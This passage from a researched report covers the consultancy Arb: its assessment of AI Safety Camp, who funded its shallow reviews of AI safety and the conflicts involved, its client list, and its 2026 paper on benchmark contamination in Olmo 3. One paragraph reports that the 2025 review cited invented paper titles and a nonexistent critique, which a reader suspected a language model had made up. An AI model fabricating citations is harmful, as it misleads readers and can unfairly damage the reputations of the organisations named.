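The LTFF was one organisation with a reason to want an assessment, since it had to decide whether to fund the camp. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the application, wrote in a comment that he had used a different approach. For what he thought was the 2023 camp, he mostly judged the research leads, who propose and run the projects, and the teams they had assembled. He was excited about only a small fraction of them and considered funding just those teams, but recommended against a grant.

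Habryka thought the LTFF's grants to earlier camps had been good. But the research leads now seemed much worse to him, so he was not comfortable relying on the camp's past record in the way Arb appeared to. If he was right, even a perfect count of the alumni of camps 4 to 6 would overstate what the tenth camp was likely to achieve.

The change he noticed was partly deliberate. According to Linsefors, the camp accepted less experienced leads because established mentors are scarce and the programme could not grow if it depended on them. Bushnaq looked briefly at the new projects and thought they were no worse on average than those from his own year. Habryka's method also relies on one person's judgement of which research is promising, which is hard to check in advance. Tracking alumni of the newer camps would be a good test of it. Holton wanted to repeat the analysis with the eighth camp, which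 was large and had a single format.

### What happened to the camp's funding

The camp survived, and in 2024 the organisers found enough money for back pay and for salaries for the tenth edition. The donations listed on Ellen's Manifund page for that edition total about $68,000, a little over a third of its cost. Ellen doesn't say there who provided the rest. Arb's figure may have persuaded some donors, but they were also reading alumni testimonials and a warning that the camp was about to close.

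The assessment did not bring the camp financial security. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page lists another funding appeal in January 2025, whose title began "We don't want to post again". Linsefors took a break from organising for the eleventh camp, according to Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Manifund donations came to about $45,000 for that camp and $40,000 for the twelfth, and a single gift made up nearly all of the latter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, offered to match donations for the twelfth camp until the end of March 2026.

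By then the organisers were relying on other evidence. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* begins with praise from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and doesn't give a cost per new researcher. Some donors may never have worried about the cost. Kwa had doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad, and one contributor to the discussion in *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* argues that the camp could be fundable under different leaders, a question Arb's assessment did not address.

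### Demand for similar evaluations

The reader who had asked about the price, posting as Cillian_, also asked whether others could commission similar assessments. Holton said Arb was definitely interested. He thought evaluating several similar programmes would be more useful than evaluating one, because Arb could compare them. He also said Arb worked with organisations of all budgets.

Other training programmes were evaluating themselves. ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment research, wrote an impact report on its second course. MATS was preparing an analysis of its alumni when Kidd commented on Arb's assessment. A programme's staff can reach its alumni more easily than an outsider can, and they don't have to pay a consultant. But they have at least as much reason as a paid consultant to want a good result.

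In late 2024 Kidd wrote on Manifund that he wanted more public impact analysis of AI safety organisations and knew of very little. He paid part of the cost of a project to produce some, though he expected it to be hard and thought it might need more money. He limited his share partly to reduce his conflict of interest as co-director of MATS. His funding is a partial answer to Bushnaq's question about who would pay for an evaluation if the programme itself didn't, but such a project might well evaluate his own programme. It is hard to tell how much demand for evaluations has grown since then, because programmes don't have to publish the assessments they commission.

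## Grants, field reviews and a wider client list, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's three recorded grants to Arb paid for quite different things, and only the smallest went towards a review of AI safety research.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $25,000 | Hiring more staff |
| November 2024 | $5,000 | Updating the 2023 shallow review |
| April 2025 | $70,000 | A retreat on AI governance |

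When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it described Arb as a consultancy that served nonprofits, "largely within the effective altruism community". That grant might have paid for a junior researcher for a few months. The retreat grant was much larger, but it paid for an event, so it is weak evidence of demand for Arb's research.

The amounts of Leech's earlier personal grants from Emergent Ventures and Open Philanthropy don't seem to be public.

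### Who paid for the shallow reviews

A shallow review is Arb's name for a broad, brief survey of who is working on what in AI safety. Leech wrote the first one in 2023 with a collaborator. They tried to summarise every active technical project they had heard of, and for many they listed staff numbers, critics, funders and a rough budget.

Nobody paid the team for the review. Leech had applied to the LTFF for a grant to cover the work, and he disclosed this in the review, as he needed to, since it encouraged readers to donate to the LTFF. He also disclosed his work with several of the groups it listed and a burrito that one research centre had once bought him. The application seems to have failed, since *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech's crowdfunding page for the next edition, says the team worked pro bono, "or rather, failed to obtain retroactive funding".

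For the 2024 edition, Leech asked for money in advance and offered three versions. A bare-bones update would cost $8,000 and take 80 hours. For $13,000 the team would check details more carefully and write more commentary, and for $17,000 it would add academic work and a polished report for policymakers. The cheapest version works out at $100 an hour, or $4,000 for a 40-hour week. This rate is the closest thing to a public price for Arb's time, and it is well above the roughly $1,500 a week that AI Safety Camp may have paid.

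Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, which tries to work out what neural networks are computing, funded the cheapest version. He thought the review was useful to newcomers but wasn't convinced that much had changed in a year. The 2023 edition had listed Nanda's own work, but it had also suggested, with low confidence, that his field probably had enough people already. His decision to fund an update after that is mildly reassuring about his motives.

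Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the project had already raised about $10,000 by the time the funder noticed it through a post on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy's $5,000 was therefore at most about a third of the budget. A private donor then offered to cover the rest. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* thanks its Manifund donors, and Open Philanthropy "for top-up funding", but gives no amounts.

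Funders affected what Arb produced. In his final report on Manifund, Leech wrote that the team had dropped the polished version of the review after comments from funders. That version was aimed at policymakers, so dropping it changed who the review was for, but there is no sign that funders asked for changes to any entry. The team spent money only on salaries and kept the surplus for 2025.

Leech also reported that only one entry had needed notable edits. This slightly understates the corrections, because the authors restored a research agenda after the person working on it pointed out that it was missing.

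For the 2025 edition, the authors spent about two hours on each entry, up from one, and went through every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They started with more than 2,000 links and kept 700 to 800. They published the data and the code that processed it, and the forecasting group QURI built a website for the results.

A one-line note near the top of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes it as an Arb project funded by Coefficient Giving. The note doesn't include the amount or whether the funder saw a draft, and it omits a donor who, according to Leech, had sent $10,000 partly for this edition.

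None of the three recorded grants was for the 2025 review. Unless the note refers only to money left over from 2024, Coefficient Giving must have paid Arb at least once more, possibly through an unpublished contract.

Arb's review still contained basic errors, despite more money and automation. A reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, complained that the three papers or posts listed under its approach had working links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist, with a placeholder for a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. The authors told another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves and had explained how they used language models. The mistake was embarrassing because Arb had proposed in 2022 to use such models to check other people's citations. The invented critique was the worst error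 because it could have unfairly damaged AE Studio's reputation.

### A funder's own grantees

Coefficient Giving has an interest in how these reviews describe the field. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders on the EA Forum. Any thorough survey will therefore include many of its grantees, and a favourable one would make its choices look good.

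Arb would find it hard to avoid this by changing funders, because the people who most want a map of AI safety research are mostly those who fund it or work in it, as Nanda's donation shows. Arb's clients are a problem too. FAR AI, a research organisation on Arb's client list, has had an entry in the reviews since 2023, although it isn't clear when it became a client.

The authors deal with this mainly by showing where the money comes from. In 2023, for example, they listed Open Philanthropy as the funder of Redwood Research's work, estimated Redwood's budget at $5.3 million and linked to criticism of the organisation. A reader of the 2024 edition added that Open Philanthropy had partly funded another project. The authors admitted that year that it was hard to track who had funded what, and how much they had given.

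They also keep a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, which could include failed work that a funder had backed. Leech published his opinions on the field separately in 2025, so the post that Coefficient Giving paid for is mostly descriptive.

The reviews don't rank projects, which limits how much the authors could favour anyone. They could still show favour in what they include and which critics they cite. In 2024 they described their criterion for adding new work as "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. They had also hoped to get more than half of the people covered to approve their entries. That is a good way to catch mistakes, but it gives those people some influence over how the review describes them. One reader wanted a criticism of "guaranteed safe AI" removed because it gave no detailed reasons. The authors kept it and recorded the objection in a footnote, which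 seems a sensible compromise.

### The client list in March 2026

Arb's home page, which Longterm Wiki preserves, named eight clients in March 2026. Some of them are easy to match to public work.

| Client | Public work that fits | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | A Stripe Press book on AI | Strong: Arb's link for Stripe leads to the book |
| Coefficient Giving | The comparison of forecasters and experts; the 2024 and 2025 shallow reviews | Strong: all three credit the funder |
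| Institute for Progress | The follow-up on forecasters for policymakers | Fairly strong: written for the institute |
| Schmidt Futures | An AI talent programme; perhaps the survey of ten hard problems | Arb confirmed the first; the second is an inference |
| Mercatus Center | The same talent programme, through Emergent Ventures | Plausible |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | A collection of scientific breakthroughs | A guess based on the subject |
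| FAR AI | None known | None |
| Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) | None known | None |

Leech and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote the book, which came out in 2025. Stripe, a payments company, owns the publisher. Stripe may have paid Arb for research, or it may have paid Leech and Patel as authors, in which case Arb may call it a client because Leech runs the firm. The book does not evaluate Stripe, so its independence matters less than that of the camp assessment or the shallow reviews.

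Arb published the other collection, of about 200 scientific breakthroughs, in December 2025. Arb's home page doesn't connect it to Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps donors fund science and would be a natural client for it.

Several projects on the home page can't be matched to a client. They include a search for places to run clinical trials, a review of progress in generative biology and a study of the economics of elite education. The list of clients also leaves out AI Safety Camp. Arb may have listed the names most likely to impress future clients, as most consultancies would.

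Even so, the client list no longer closely matches Open Philanthropy's description of Arb in 2023. Only Coefficient Giving and FAR AI are clearly part of the network around effective altruism and AI safety. Stripe is a large company, and SCSP is a Washington think tank on technology and national security.

Some of Arb's clients share funders. Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Futures and founded SCSP. FAR AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, another of the Schmidts' organisations. Some of what FAR AI pays Arb may therefore come indirectly from funders who also pay Arb directly. If Arb upset either Coefficient Giving or the Schmidts, it could risk losing several clients.

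Most of the 37 projects that Arb completed in 2025 were private, so the public work above can't show which clients paid it the most. A very rough estimate of its total income that year is $900,000, which assumes that all 4.8 full-time staff worked 48 weeks at $4,000 per person per week, a rate based on the price of the 2024 review. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since private clients may pay different rates and some of the work was unpaid.

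### An evaluation without a client

Arb's pro bono paper of February 2026 examined the claim that higher scores on standard tests mean AI models are getting better at reasoning. Models can also score well because their training data contained the answers. Developers try to remove copies of test questions, but their filters mostly look for matching words.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that look different from a test question but would teach a model what it needs to answer that question. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the texts closest to each test question, and had a language model judge which were true duplicates.

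The training data contained at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The training data also contained exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

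The researchers measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and then checking its score on the other half. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, its accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On a similar test built from detective stories, it stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because the model improves at one test without getting better at the wider skill.

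The evidence that the gains are "shallow" is weaker than the evidence that contamination raises scores. Random guessing gets about 24% on the detective test, so the test was probably too hard to reveal a moderate improvement in reasoning. Training on duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a useful skill than a shallow gain. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

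They then tested a more realistic rate of four duplicates of each seen question per 10,000 training examples. In three models, scores on unseen MuSR questions were 10 to 11 percentage points higher than without duplicates. However, they had estimated this rate from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows how this much contamination could affect scores on a test like MuSR, but not that published MuSR scores are inflated. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training.

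Working without a client let Arb publish a result that AI developers might not have wanted to pay for. It also limited the research, because the team could afford to search only 1% of Olmo's pretraining data, although it searched all of the much smaller set of data from later training. Arb was less careful in its own summary, which Longterm Wiki preserves, and claimed that the team searched "the entire training corpus".

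The paper credits Leech with "funding" and names no outside funder. Five of its seven authors give Arb as their affiliation.

Arb could do this evaluation without anyone's permission because Olmo's developers had released their data. Companies that keep their training data secret are much harder to check. The authors thanked the developers for responding "with grace to criticism" and warned that it would be unfair to assume Olmo was unusually contaminated. Arb next wants to estimate how much of AI's apparent progress comes from memorising tests, from training on narrow tasks, from sophisticated pattern-matching and from more general reasoning. It expects this to take a lot more work, and three times as much for closed models, which would be a lot to do unpaid.

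### Funding changes in 2026

Coefficient Giving had invited proposals for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, and planned to spend $8–10 million on them. On 25 February 2026 it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the applications it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced.

The invitation covered work that might have interested Arb, such as tools that check facts or trace a claim to its original source. Arb was also building AI tools of some kind that year. But there is no public sign that it applied, and for-profit applicants faced a higher bar. The grants for hiring and for the 2024 review came from Open Philanthropy's programme for building the community that works on catastrophic risks, so Arb may not have lost any funding from the closure.

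Leech was also increasingly giving money away. Longterm Wiki's copy of Manifund's list of regrantors gives him a budget of $125,000. In 2025 he gave $10,000 to a project by Peli Grietzer, who co-wrote the contamination paper. Leech disclosed that Grietzer had worked on several Arb projects and that the usual funders had turned this project down. He argued that working with Grietzer had shown him abilities that the proposal didn't. That may well be true, but friendship can distort this sort of judgement. *Find funding fast*, a post on the EA Forum, names Leech as one of three initial reviewers for a newer programme of small AI safety grants.

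The latest sign of this change is a comment on Manifund in which Leech agreed to fund the 2026 edition of the shallow review in full. Three years earlier, he had failed to get paid for the first edition. He disclosed that he had run earlier editions and wrote that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. He trusted the team because it had done most of the work before. He also thought people would still have to do much of the work by hand, because AI had organised the field badly in experiments the year before.
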